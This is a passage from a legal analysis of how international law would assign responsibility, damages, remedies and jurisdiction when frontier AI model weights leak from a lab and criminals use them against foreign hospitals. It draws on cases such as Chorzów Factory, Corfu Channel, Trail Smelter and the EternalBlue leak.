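Whichever side proposed a percentage would need evidence for it. Congo argued that Uganda should pay for 45% of all war damage, a figure meant to match the share of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence. The Court found that this figure had no basis in law or in fact. An equal split among States A, C and D would be just as arbitrary.

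State B does not have to pursue all of them together. The climate opinion confirms that an injured state can invoke one state's responsibility without invoking that of every other state that may be responsible.

### Whether the gang would have had an open model anyway

Reparation should restore the situation that "would, in all probability, have existed" without the wrongful act. The International Court of Justice took this formula from the 1928 Chorzów Factory judgment. State A can use this formula to argue that an equally capable open-weight model would soon have appeared, and that the gang would have used that model for the same attacks.

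Some evidence supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap between open and closed models at less than a year. In October, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers saw China's embrace of open-weight models closing the capability gap with the United States.

These are general trends, but a court would need the date when an open model, with any safeguards removed, could first have done what the gang did with the particular model that was stolen. If the lab had never released the stolen model, perhaps because of its hacking abilities, that model could be further ahead of open models than published comparisons suggest. An open model might also match the stolen one at writing software but not at breaking into hospital networks.

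A court would probably consider State A's argument, even though State B could object, with some moral force, that the stolen model did the damage and the gang never touched the open one. The Chorzów formula requires a comparison with a world in which the breach did not happen, and the open model would still exist in that world.

It is less clear which state would have to prove when an equivalent model would have appeared. The Court's general rule is that the party alleging a fact must prove it, so State B could insist that State A prove the date. State A would reply that the date is part of causation, which State B must prove. No court has resolved this for AI models.

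### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose that the attacks cost State B $900 million over 18 months, at a steady $50 million a month from the first attack. An equivalent open model appears at the end of month 6, by which time State B has lost $300 million. Investigators conclude that the gang needed the stolen model for attacks that account for 40% of this early loss. It could have carried out the others with older open models or ordinary hacking tools. The loss that State B can trace to the leak is:

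$300 million × 40% = $120 million

The remaining $780 million is real damage, but on these assumptions State B would have suffered it without the leak.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Calculation | Loss traced to the leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million × 40% | $120 million |
| The open model appears at month 3 | $150 million × 40% | $60 million |
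| The open model appears at month 12 | $600 million × 40% | $240 million |
| No equivalent appears within 18 months | $900 million × 40% | $360 million |
| Only 20% of the early loss needed the stolen model | $300 million × 20% | $60 million |
| 80% of the early loss needed the stolen model | $300 million × 80% | $240 million |
| The worst attacks come early, so $600 million falls before month 6 | $600 million × 40% | $240 million |
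| The attacks start slowly, so $100 million falls before month 6 | $100 million × 40% | $40 million |

If the open model appears at month 12 and 80% of the loss before then would not have occurred without the stolen model, State B can trace $480 million to the leak. If the open model appears at month 3 and the share is 20%, the figure is $30 million. Each side could probably find respectable experts to support its preferred numbers.

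The court must use the date on which the open model would have been available without the leak. Suppose that the model's developers learned from the leaked weights and would otherwise have finished in month 10. State A should not benefit from progress that the leak made possible, so the court should use month 10, which raises the result to $200 million. The gang would also need time to adapt the open model. If this took two months after the original date, the cut-off would move to month 8 and the result would be $160 million.

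A later start by the gang has the opposite effect. If the gang had begun its attacks four months later and the open model had still appeared on the same day, State B would have lost only $100 million by that day and could have traced $40 million to the leak.

Some of the later losses may also belong in the claim. The gang might have used the stolen model in month 4 to plant hidden access in a hospital's network, then used that access in month 9. The release of an open model in between does not explain that damage. If such attacks cost $50 million, the original result of $120 million rises to $170 million.

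The 40% is probably the hardest figure to prove. Experts could run older open models against copies of the hospitals' systems and see which break-ins they can reproduce. But skilled criminals may achieve more with a weak model than the experts do in a test, and the stolen model may have increased the number of attacks by making each one cheaper. With such evidence, a court might prefer a global sum to a precise calculation.

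Whether proper diligence would have prevented the theft is a separate question. Suppose the evidence suggests a 70% chance that it would have. A proportional rule would give State B 70% of $120 million, or $84 million. The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment instead supports an all-or-nothing approach. If the court is sufficiently certain that diligence would have prevented the theft, State B can recover the full $120 million. Otherwise, it recovers nothing for the theft.

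The 2022 judgment does not clearly offer a way around this. The International Court of Justice noted that other tribunals had accepted weaker proof in cases with many victims and reduced their awards to reflect the uncertainty. But the Court itself used global sums to value injuries whose cause was already clear. State B should therefore focus on proving how the thief got in and which missing measure would have stopped the theft before arguing over the percentages.

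## What can be repaired when the weights cannot be recalled

If State B can trace $120 million of damage to State A's carelessness, it will probably want compensation, the leaked files deleted, State A's security fixed and perhaps an admission of fault. International law has a remedy for each demand, but some of these remedies can achieve little once the weights have leaked.

The law of reparation starts from the Chorzów Factory case, which arose after Poland took over a nitrate factory in Upper Silesia from German companies in 1922. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held in 1928 that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal ...". A state must therefore restore what it can and pay compensation for the rest. This principle is now settled law. Under the Articles on State Responsibility,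 reparation takes the form of restitution, compensation and satisfaction, alone or together.

A responsible state must also end any continuing breach and, if circumstances require, offer guarantees that it will not repeat it. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated these duties separately from reparation, as the Articles do. An injured state that cannot prove any loss can therefore still ask for the breach to end.

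### Stopping what still continues

In the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, the tribunal held that it could order cessation, meaning that a state must stop a wrongful act, only if the act was continuing and the rule it breached was still in force. French agents had sunk a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour in 1985. France later promised New Zealand that it would keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but took them home early. New Zealand asked the tribunal to order France to return them to Hao. The tribunal refused because the three years had run out.

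The theft from State A's lab ended when the copying ended, so an order to stop it would be pointless. Other failures may continue:

- State A still lets its labs keep other covered weights under the inadequate rules.
- It has not warned all the states in danger.
- It knows that a gang is running the model on computers in its territory and leaves them running.

State B could ask a court to order State A to end each of these. State A might reply that it no longer needs to protect weights that anyone can download. That is probably right for the leaked model, but not for the lab's next one. Even for the leaked model, it is wrong if State C has kept its copy secret, because a second thief could still take the weights from the lab.

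### Restitution and partial restitution

Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act. Under Article 35, a state need not make restitution if this is materially impossible or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Once others have copied the weights, no government can make them secret again, so full restitution is materially impossible.

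But a state is excused only "to the extent" that restitution is impossible, so State A must still do what it can. It could delete surplus copies held by its own agencies, order companies in its territory to take down the files, and destroy copies that its police seize. It could not refuse merely because its own statutes made this difficult, since domestic legal and political obstacles do not count as material impossibility.

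Third parties' rights may limit restitution. In the *Forests of Central Rhodopia* case of 1933, an arbitrator refused to order the return of forests partly because third parties had since acquired rights in them. A university in State A that downloaded the weights in good faith to study the leak might have a similar objection, though a weaker one if it knew the files were stolen. Searching every private computer in State A would more clearly be a disproportionate burden, because copies would remain abroad.

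State B should seek repair of its own losses rather than ask the lab to destroy its original model. If State A's police seize a server holding the keys to State B's encrypted hospital records, handing over the keys would restore records that money can only partly replace. Destroying the lab's original would leave the gang's copy untouched and deprive defenders of the model they need to test their systems.

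### Which losses State B can claim

Compensation covers any financially assessable damage that restitution leaves unrepaired. The International Law Commission's draft commentary on the Articles (2001) collects examples of what states have recovered. None involves software, but a court could apply most of them to hospitals without much difficulty.

| State B's loss | Prospects | Closest precedent |
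|---|---|---|
| Ruined hospital computers | Good | In Corfu Channel, the Court awarded the replacement cost of the destroyer *Saumarez* |
| Medical care and pensions after deaths and injuries | Good | The same judgment included £50,048 for pensions, treatment and related costs |
| Suffering of patients and bereaved families | Good in principle, but hard to value | The umpire in the *Lusitania* claims of 1923 held that mental suffering is a real injury |
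| Outside specialists who restore the networks | Good if the cost is reasonable | Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing debris from a Soviet satellite |
| Ordinary working time of police and officials | Poor | In the *Saiga* case of 1999, a tribunal treated officials' time as part of a state's normal functions |
| Affront to State B's rights as a state | A declaration rather than money | The *Saiga* tribunal considered its finding of wrongfulness adequate reparation |

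The satellite, Cosmos 954, crashed in northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed only costs that were reasonable, closely connected to the crash and possible to calculate. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million Canadian dollars, about half the amount claimed, without admitting responsibility. State B could use Canada's criteria for its own claim. The settlement is weaker evidence of what the law requires, because Canada also relied on treaties and the two governments compromised.

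State B's accountants should separate extra spending from spending that would have happened anyway. A hospital can claim overtime pay for its IT staff during the attack, but not their usual salaries.

### The cost of harm that has not happened

Nobody has attacked State E yet, but after the leak it spends $10 million on emergency repairs to software that both its hospitals and State B's hospitals use. Whether it can recover that money from State A matters a great deal, because many countries will be in State E's position and only a few in State B's.

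Practice in environmental cases supports State E. According to the International Law Commission, where a wrongful act has caused or threatened environmental damage, payments have covered expenses reasonably incurred in "preventing or remedying pollution". In a later case, Nicaragua had dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland, and in 2015 Costa Rica built a dyke to stop one of them from doing further damage. In 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to pay the full cost of the dyke, $152,606.

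State A would point out that Nicaragua had already wronged Costa Rica by digging on its territory. If a breach of the prevention duty requires actual harm, State E has no claim yet. State E would answer that emergency spending is itself a harm. That is sensible, but it goes beyond the precedents and would let any worried government create a claim by spending money.

A court could limit the last problem by asking whether the spending was a reasonable response to a specific danger. Under that test, a hospital that repairs a flaw the model is known to be able to exploit has a good case, but a ministry that uses the leak as a reason to replace every computer in the country does not.

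The amount may also be smaller than State E expects. Suppose that an equally capable open model would have appeared six months later and forced State E to make the same repairs. The leak then only brought the work forward. If doing it in a hurry added $2 million, and having $10 million available for another six months was worth 4% a year, the loss is:

$2 million + ($10 million × 4% × ½) = $2.2 million

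The remaining $7.8 million is money that State E would soon have had to spend anyway.

### Declarations, apologies and inquiries

Satisfaction addresses injury that cannot be measured in money. It can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. It must not be out of proportion to the injury or humiliate the responsible state. A court's declaration of the breach is often enough. In Corfu Channel, the Court held that its finding that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty was itself satisfaction.

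The commentary to the Articles mentions an inquiry into the causes of an accident as a possible form of satisfaction. After a leak, this could be very useful, unlike an apology, which will not help a hospital defend itself. An honest account of how the thief got in would show other governments which weaknesses to look for in their own labs. State A could explain what went wrong and still keep the details of its current defences secret.

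The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal declared that France had broken its promise and recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund to promote friendly relations with New Zealand. State A might similarly pay into a fund to protect foreign hospitals. A tribunal could recommend such a fund more easily than it could order one.

### Four cases and what they ordered

The best-known awards suggest how much State B could expect from a court.

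| Case | Money | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel (1949) | £843,947 | Declaration against the United Kingdom over its minesweeping |
| Trail Smelter (1938 and 1941) | $78,000 | A permanent operating regime with monitoring |
| Pulp Mills (2010) | None | Declaration that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties |
| Costa Rica v. Nicaragua (2018) | $378,890.59 | None in this judgment, which only fixed the amount |

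Paparinskis (2024) points out in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* that the International Court of Justice awarded compensation only once in the twentieth century, in *Corfu Channel*. The Court awarded the United Kingdom everything it asked for: £700,087 for the *Saumarez*, £93,812 for the *Volage*, and the sum for casualties. But Albania did not pay. The two governments agreed on $2 million in 1992 and completed the settlement in 1996. The award had been worth almost $2.4 million in 1949, so the United Kingdom accepted less than the original figure even before inflation.

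In Trail Smelter, the United States claimed more than $1.8 million before interest and won $78,000, which the arbitrators based on the reduced value of the affected land. They then spent more than two years testing ways to control the fumes. The final regime set maximum hourly emissions according to the season, the time of day and the wind, and required instruments to record the weather and the sulphur dioxide. Canada had to pay for any further damage from fumes, even if the smelter had followed the regime.

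In the Costa Rican case, the Court had to value environmental damage that had no market price. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million, including $2.9 million for that damage. The Court rejected Costa Rica's method of calculation, assessed the damage as a whole and awarded $120,000 for the lost benefits of the wetland. It added $2,708.39 for restoration, $236,032.16 for Costa Rica's expenses and $20,150.04 in interest. Nicaragua paid within weeks. A court might assess the loss of irreplaceable medical research data similarly, and State B should expect a cautious figure.

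### Whether the order for the future matters more

These cases give some support to the view that State B should care more about State A's future conduct than about compensation. The sums were modest, and one was paid only after almost half a century. The Trail regime, by contrast, dealt with future cross-border fumes. The argument is stronger for weights, because better security can still protect the next model even though no payment can recover the leaked one.

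State B could therefore ask for *guarantees of non-repetition*, which are preventive measures that go beyond a promise to do better. After the ignored warnings in January and May, it might ask State A to:

- make SL4 binding for its most dangerous weights by a fixed date;
- have independent inspectors check every lab that holds such weights; and
- require labs to report any theft within days.

It is difficult to get a court to order this. The Trail Smelter arbitrators could impose a regime because both governments had agreed in advance to let them. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice refused Argentina's request for guarantees of non-repetition. The Court presumes that a state will act in good faith after losing a case, and it orders such guarantees only in special circumstances.

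Germany did somewhat better in the LaGrand case, which arose because American authorities failed to tell arrested Germans that they could contact their consulate. The Court held in 2001 that the United States had met Germany's request for a general assurance by committing to a programme of better compliance. It also let the United States choose the means. A court would probably treat State A the same way, requiring adequate protection without prescribing SL4.

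Even a clear order may not change what local officials do. In 2004 the Court told the United States to review the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals who had not received the same consular information. Texas executed one of them, José Medellín, in 2008 without the required review. If provinces regulate the labs in State A, a promise by the central government could fail in the same way.

Monitoring is also harder, because State B cannot measure the security of a foreign data centre from outside, the way instruments can measure sulphur dioxide on either side of a border. State A will not want foreign inspectors near its most valuable weights, and a detailed report on a lab's defences would help the next spy. Both governments might accept an independent inspector who told State B only whether the lab had passed. They would also need a way to update the rules, since a standard that is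 strict in 2026 may be useless by 2029.

The forward-looking order is also a poor substitute for payment when victims need money. A new security rule does not support the family of a patient who died, and a government that can settle every claim with promises has less reason to be careful. The scale of the loss also matters, because an award of $120 million would be a much more serious remedy than $78,000 was, even allowing for inflation.

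On balance, the claim is right about what would best protect State B and other countries, but not about what a court is likely to order. State B's best chance of getting detailed security commitments is probably to accept less money in a settlement. Negotiation can produce such commitments even after a disappointing judgment. A few months after Pulp Mills, Argentina and Uruguay agreed to monitor the mill and the river through a joint scientific program, in a form the Court had not ordered.

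### Dividing the bill between State A and State C

If State C's theft also breached a duty to State B, two states are responsible for the same damage. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) warns that existing rules often make it very difficult to divide reparation between states that contribute to an indivisible injury. Under the International Court of Justice's judgment against Uganda, one responsible state may have to pay in full, or payment may be divided among those responsible.

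The commentary to the Articles leans towards full payment, noting that tribunals have generally not reduced reparation when someone else's conduct also contributed to the damage. Corfu Channel is one of its examples. This changes if a court can separate the losses. For example, if State C itself used the weights to attack a power station and the gang attacked only hospitals, State A could ask the court to consider the power station losses separately.

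An arbitration over the *Zafiro*, an American supply ship, shows one way to handle damage that cannot be divided among those who caused it. In 1898 the ship's crew joined in looting British property in the Philippines, and local insurgents took an unknown share. The tribunal held the United States liable for the whole loss but refused to add interest, because others had clearly done a considerable part of the damage. State A could suggest the same compromise, which avoids inventing a percentage for each party's share.

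State B cannot collect compensation for the same loss twice. If the traceable damage is $120 million and State C has already paid $50 million towards it, State A owes at most $70 million. State A may then try to recover part of its payment from State C. The Articles leave that possibility open but do not specify each state's share, so State A would have little guidance, and it would be arguing against an intelligence service that may deny everything.

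State C may also owe State B nothing, because its peacetime espionage may have broken no duty to State B. In that case, no other responsible state would share the compensation. On the commentary's approach, State A would still have to pay for all the damage that its own breach caused. Otherwise, State B's patients would bear part of the loss. The result still seems harsh, since the thief acted deliberately and State A was only careless.

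### When State B was careless too

Article 39 requires a court to take account of wilful or negligent conduct that contributed to the injury, whether by the injured state or by the victims it claims for. The rule is settled, but weak security is not always negligent. A poor hospital with old computers may have done its best, and State A cannot demand that every potential victim abroad have first-class defences.

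The clearest case is one in which State A warns State B about a flaw with a free repair, but State B's health ministry forgets to pass the warning on. The gang later uses that flaw to cause $30 million of the $120 million in damage. If the court attributes the $30 million entirely to State B's negligence, it awards $90 million. If it finds both states equally at fault for the $30 million, it awards $105 million. State A could not argue for this reduction if it had sent no warning and the flaw was not publicly known.

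State B must also take reasonable steps to limit the damage after the attack begins. In a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia, the International Court of Justice said that an injured state cannot claim compensation for damage it could have avoided by taking necessary measures. If a hospital discovers the intrusion on Monday but leaves its backups connected until Friday, State B may be unable to claim for the backups lost that week. The court would have to judge the staff by what they knew on Monday, when they may reasonably have put keeping intensive care running first.

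Delay in making a claim can also affect compensation. In LaGrand, the Court criticised Germany for starting proceedings very late, and said that it would have considered the delay if Germany had asked for compensation. State B should therefore tell State A about the damage promptly, even if it needs more time to calculate how much to claim.

### The Commission's work on compensation

The Articles devote only two sentences to compensation. Shao calls the general rules "strikingly thin and abstract" in *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*. The International Law Commission added compensation to its programme in May 2025 and appointed Paparinskis as special rapporteur. According to the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), Paparinskis introduced a first report on 7 July 2026 and summed up the debate a week later. The Commission sent no draft rules to its drafting committee during that session,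 so State B cannot yet cite any.

The agenda Paparinskis proposed includes several questions that would affect a claim over leaked weights: how to treat several causes or several responsible states, whether a state can claim for damage to its economy as a whole, and whether an award should reflect the responsible state's ability to pay. The project covers only compensation for wrongful acts, not payment without a breach.

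The members disagree about how general the rules should be. Paparinskis's proposal assumed that the consequences of a wrongful act do not vary with the duty breached, unless a special rule applies. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, argued for tailoring compensation to the duty breached, because courts value a seized investment, a human rights abuse and a damaged wetland very differently. General rules would suit State B better in one respect because it could rely on them without first proving that a leak resembles pollution. But they might be too vague to help with State E's emergency repairs, for which environmental cases offer the most useful guidance.

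Oyarzábal also raised the problem of interest, which is not automatic and can eventually exceed the original loss. In one investment case, the tribunal awarded about $16 million for a property that was worth $4.15 million when it was expropriated 22 years earlier. For State B's $120 million, simple interest at 4% would add $96 million over 20 years. Compound interest, which investment tribunals often award but other international courts seldom do, would add about $143 million. In a long dispute, the choice of interest rule could therefore affect the award more than many of the arguments about causation.

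Oyarzábal supports a safeguard against crippling awards, partly because the threat of one may discourage governments from regulating in the public interest. That concern applies poorly to a leak, because State A would be paying for having regulated too little, and a large award would normally encourage it to protect other weights. The exception is open release, where fear of liability might lead a government to forbid useful models that pose little danger. A home state rich enough to host a frontier lab would also find it hard to call $120 million crippling, though claims from dozens of countries over the same leak could add up to a crippling sum.

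## Bringing the claim and enforcing it

A single leak could alarm almost every government, but few could claim compensation for their own losses, and most would struggle to find a court with jurisdiction. The rules on who may claim and how a state may enforce its rights are largely settled. It is less clear whether a duty to secure weights protects each state separately or all states together.

### Who may claim

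Under Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state can claim as an injured state if the responsible state owed the duty to it individually. It can also claim if the responsible state owed the duty to a group of states, or to all states, and the breach specially affected the claimant. State B qualifies either way because the gang attacked its hospitals. State B must notify State A of its claim, and may specify what State A should stop doing and what reparation it wants.

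State A might argue that private hospitals should first sue in its own courts, as foreigners must usually do before their government takes up their case. This objection is fairly weak. The International Law Commission makes an exception for victims who had no relevant connection with the responsible state when they suffered the injury, and State B's patients had no dealings with State A.

State E, which has spent money on repairs but has not been attacked, may have to rely on Article 48. This allows a state that is not injured to claim if the breached duty protects a collective interest of a group it belongs to, or is owed to the international community as a whole. For example, the International Court of Justice held in 2022 that The Gambia, as a party to the Genocide Convention, could sue Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, although the alleged crimes had not specially affected The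 Gambia. Under Article 48, State E could demand that State A end a continuing breach, guarantee not to repeat it, and compensate State B, but it could not claim the cost of its own repairs.

The best argument that the duty to secure weights is owed to all states comes from the Court's 2025 climate opinion. The Court held that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. Leaked weights also endanger many countries at once, and nobody can predict which ones a criminal will attack. But the Court relied on all states' common interest in shared resources such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Hospital computers are not a shared resource, so a court could easily decide that State A owed its duty only to the states it put at risk.

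State E has a slightly better argument if the model could help someone make a weapon that might kill people everywhere, such as an engineered virus. But no court has extended the climate ruling to a technology, and State E would still need a court with jurisdiction.

### Which home states accept the Court's jurisdiction

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. A state can give general consent in advance by declaring that it accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and about 75 states have done so. The respondent can rely on any exceptions in the claimant's declaration as well as its own.

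| Home state | Example of a lab based there | Accepts compulsory jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | No, it withdrew its acceptance in 1985 during the *Nicaragua* case |
| China | DeepSeek | No |
| France | Mistral | No, it withdrew in 1974 after Australia and New Zealand sued over its nuclear tests |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Yes, but not for disputes with current or former Commonwealth members |
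| Canada | Cohere | Yes, but not for disputes with other Commonwealth members |

The Commonwealth exception would prevent India, Nigeria or Australia from using the declaration to sue the United Kingdom over a leak from a London lab. Other claimants must give the British government six months' notice. The United Kingdom can change its declaration with immediate effect, so it could use those six months to exclude disputes about AI. The declaration also excludes claims by states that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than 12 months before filing.

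A state can also consent through a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty's terms, and the United States has old commercial treaties with such clauses. State B would have to show that the treaty covered the leak, which is hard when the treaty mainly protects State B's citizens and companies inside State A. A state can instead accept jurisdiction after another state sues it, as Albania did by letter in 1947. Few governments would volunteer to defend a large claim, but one might if it was confident of winning or wanted to end a damaging dispute.

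State B should also avoid asking the Court to rule on whether State C acted unlawfully if State C is not taking part in the case. In *Monetary Gold* (1954), the Court refused to decide a claim that depended on whether Albania, which was not taking part, had acted unlawfully. State B can allege that State C copied the weights while limiting its legal claim to State A's failure to protect them.

### Arbitration and advisory opinions

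Arbitration also requires consent, but State A may find it more acceptable. The two governments can choose arbitrators who understand computer security, limit the questions the tribunal decides, and keep the hearings closed. Closed hearings matter when the evidence describes how a lab protects its model weights. State A could also agree in advance to pay any award up to a fixed amount, which would make its risk easier to explain to its legislature.

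An *advisory opinion* does not require State A's consent. The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice any legal question, and in 2023 it requested the climate opinion by consensus, after a campaign led by Vanuatu. A group of states could campaign for a similar request on whether the prevention duty applies to covered weights. A clear answer would remove one of the largest uncertainties in State B's case.

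The opinion would not be binding, and it would not award State B any money. The Court would be unlikely to decide whether State A had been careless, because that would come close to settling a dispute without State A's consent. The Court might also reject State B's view of the law, which would leave State B worse off than if nobody had asked for an opinion.

### Missouri's judgment against China

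State B or its hospitals could try suing State A in State B's courts, but state immunity normally protects a foreign government there. Many countries make exceptions for commercial activities and some injuries on their territory, though they usually keep immunity for governmental acts, such as regulating a laboratory.

The American state of Missouri tested these limits in April 2020, when it sued nine Chinese defendants over COVID-19, including the national government, the ruling party, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It accused them, among other things, of allowing the virus to spread and hoarding protective equipment. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Covid Lawsuits Against China* (2025), the American exception for injuries applies only when both the conduct and the injury occur in the United States. An appeals court found that most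 of the claims concerned governmental activity, and it let only the hoarding claim continue because it concerned commercial activity.

China did not appear in court. In March 2025 a federal judge accepted Missouri's unchallenged evidence and found that the defendants had broken antitrust law. Dodge (2025) reports in *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* that Missouri's expert estimated the state would lose $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051. The judge added about $123 million for overpriced equipment and tripled the sum, as antitrust law allows, to almost $24.5 billion. Dodge calls the calculations fanciful and notes that the judgment does not discuss causation. Congo's similar claim against Uganda failed on causation.

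Collecting the money is harder still. A foreign state's property has separate protection, so Missouri can seize the Chinese state's property only if it was used for the commercial activity the claim is based on. Dodge points out that it is hard to imagine what property China used in the United States to hoard masks. Missouri also can't seize a pork producer's assets just because the producer has a Chinese owner.

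Mississippi won a similar judgment for more than $25 billion in November 2025, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025). On 31 August 2026, Hubei province and the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked the Missouri court to cancel its judgment, as The Epoch Times' *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) reports. Missouri replied that the request came too late.

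Wuhan's city government and the two scientific institutions sued Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court, which accepted the case in November. The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reports that they want 356 billion yuan (about $53 billion). They may not collect either, because Missouri probably has no property in China, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit*. But if Missouri seized protected Chinese assets, China could respond by targeting American property in China, including property that does not belong to Missouri, according to the same post.

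A claim over leaked weights would face the same obstacles. State A's failure to inspect a lab is governmental conduct, and it happened in State A. The commercial exception might help if a state-owned lab lost the weights while selling access to the model. A private lab has no state immunity, so the hospitals might do better to sue it, but that suit would not establish State A's responsibility.

### Proving what happened inside a lab

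In an international case, State B must normally prove the facts it relies on. Its investigators can show what happened in the hospitals, but the lab holds most of the evidence about the theft, such as records of who opened which files, and State A's agencies may hold secret reports about State C.

The level of proof depends on the accusation. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice required fully conclusive evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. An accusation of poor supervision is less serious, so State B could reasonably ask for a less demanding standard. State B can also use circumstantial evidence, which the Court relied on in *Corfu Channel* to infer Albania's knowledge. Suppose State A's regulator received an urgent report from the lab on Monday, called an emergency meeting on Tuesday and asked a foreign website to remove the files on Wednesday. Even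 if State B never saw the report, it could ask the Court to infer from the meeting and the request that the regulator knew about the theft by Tuesday.

State B may also ask the Court to draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that a missing document would have hurt the state that withheld it. The Court can call on a state to produce a document and formally note a refusal, but it has been cautious about drawing inferences from one. In *Corfu Channel*, the United Kingdom withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, Serbia supplied minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out. The Court declined Bosnia's request to order the full text, partly because Bosnia had plenty of other evidence.

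State B should therefore make precise requests, such as asking for the date on which State A's regulator first learned of the theft. State A would find this much harder to refuse than a demand for all its intelligence on State C, because the answer need not reveal a source. State A could provide a summary or let an independent expert examine the logs in private. If it rejected every such arrangement, a tribunal could more reasonably draw an adverse inference. If the logs never existed, State B would have to argue instead that State A should have required the lab to keep them.

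State B might also get evidence directly from the company. American law lets courts order people in the United States to produce evidence for some foreign and international proceedings. The Gambia relied on this law to seek Facebook's records for its case against Myanmar. A judge granted much of the request in 2021, but another judge overturned the main part because of a law protecting private communications. Security logs might not raise the same problem, but a US court could still refuse to order the company to disclose them if they contained trade secrets or classified information.

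State B's own spies may have the best evidence of State A's negligence, but using it could expose them or reveal that State B had been inside State A's networks. In Corfu Channel, the Court used evidence from Britain's minesweeping but held that the operation was unlawful. State B could similarly prove its case and still face a claim from State A over how it obtained the evidence.

### Countermeasures

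A state that wins its case may still be unable to enforce the judgment. Judgments of the International Court of Justice are binding, and the UN Security Council can act if a state ignores one. But the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom are permanent members with a veto. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution, sought by Nicaragua, that called on it to comply with the judgment over the contras.

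State B may then consider *countermeasures*, which are acts that would normally break a duty to State A but are lawful because they respond to State A's own breach. For example, State B could suspend State A's landing rights under an aviation treaty. State B doesn't need a judgment first, but if a court later finds that State A committed no breach, State B will have broken the treaty without an excuse.

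The Articles on State Responsibility set several conditions:

- *Notice.* State B must first ask State A to meet its obligations, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It can skip the announcement and offer if it urgently needs to preserve its rights.
- *Proportionality.* The response must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of the seriousness of the breach and the rights involved.
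- *Reversibility.* State B should, as far as possible, choose a measure that it can undo.
- *Limits.* It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or disregard the immunity of diplomats.

State B must also lift its countermeasures once State A complies. It must suspend them if the breach has ended and a court or tribunal that can bind both states is hearing the dispute, unless State A is obstructing the proceedings in bad faith.

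Proportionality is a matter of judgement. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia built its own version and diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. In State B's case, suspending landing rights worth $100 million a year might be proportionate to traceable damage of $120 million, but cancelling every trade agreement between the two countries probably would not be.

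A state may take countermeasures only to make the responsible state comply with its obligations, because each government decides for itself whether it has been wronged. A right to punish would invite retaliation from a state that thinks it did nothing wrong. If a countermeasure is reversible, both governments can return to normal relations after a mistake or a settlement.

This limits what State B can achieve after a leak, because State A cannot recall the weights, even under pressure. State B can still press for warnings, better protection of other models, or compensation State A owes. It could not lawfully retaliate by publishing the weights of another model from State A, because nobody could undo that and it would endanger other countries.

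*A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* (Jensen and Watts, 2017) explains that a duty of diligence could make countermeasures more common, because a victim that cannot identify or reach the hackers could act against the state that failed to stop them. This would help State B, but it would also expose governments to retaliation for attacks they did not order. State E's position is less certain, because the Articles leave open whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures. Estonia has supported collective countermeasures against cyber operations, and France has opposed them.

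State A has a similar problem with State C, because many governments do not accept that merely copying a file violates sovereignty. Kurosaki explains that without a recognised breach, the victim of such a theft cannot take countermeasures. It is left mainly with *retorsion*, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats. State B can also use retorsion against State A without first proving a breach.

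### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The closest real case to a dangerous leak from a home state began with hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). One was EternalBlue, an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer). According to EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, a group called the Shadow Brokers claimed in August 2016 to have stolen tools from hackers linked to the NSA, and it published several of them in April 2017.

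Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread around the world, locking files, demanding payment and disrupting Britain's National Health Service. On 27 June, NotPetya used the same exploit in an attack centred on Ukraine and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide.

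Governments publicly blamed the attackers. The Council on Foreign Relations (2017) records that officials around the world also criticised the NSA, and that Chinese state media blamed the United States. But no state appears to have brought a formal legal claim against the United States for losing the exploit.

That is striking because attribution would have been easier than with a private lab. If the NSA failed to protect its own tools, that failure was the conduct of the United States. CCDCOE's *Scenario 07*, a hypothetical case from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, considers whether a state breaches due diligence when it fails to prevent the theft of its hacking tools. The answer depends on whether the state owed an obligation to prevent the theft, and to whom.

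### Why no state claimed

Doubt about the law is one possible reason. In 2017 governments had agreed only on a voluntary norm against knowingly allowing cyberattacks from their territory, and the attackers did not need American territory to use EternalBlue. No treaty clearly required governments to keep hacking tools secure, although The Wire, an Indian news site, published an argument that the United States might have breached international non-proliferation obligations.

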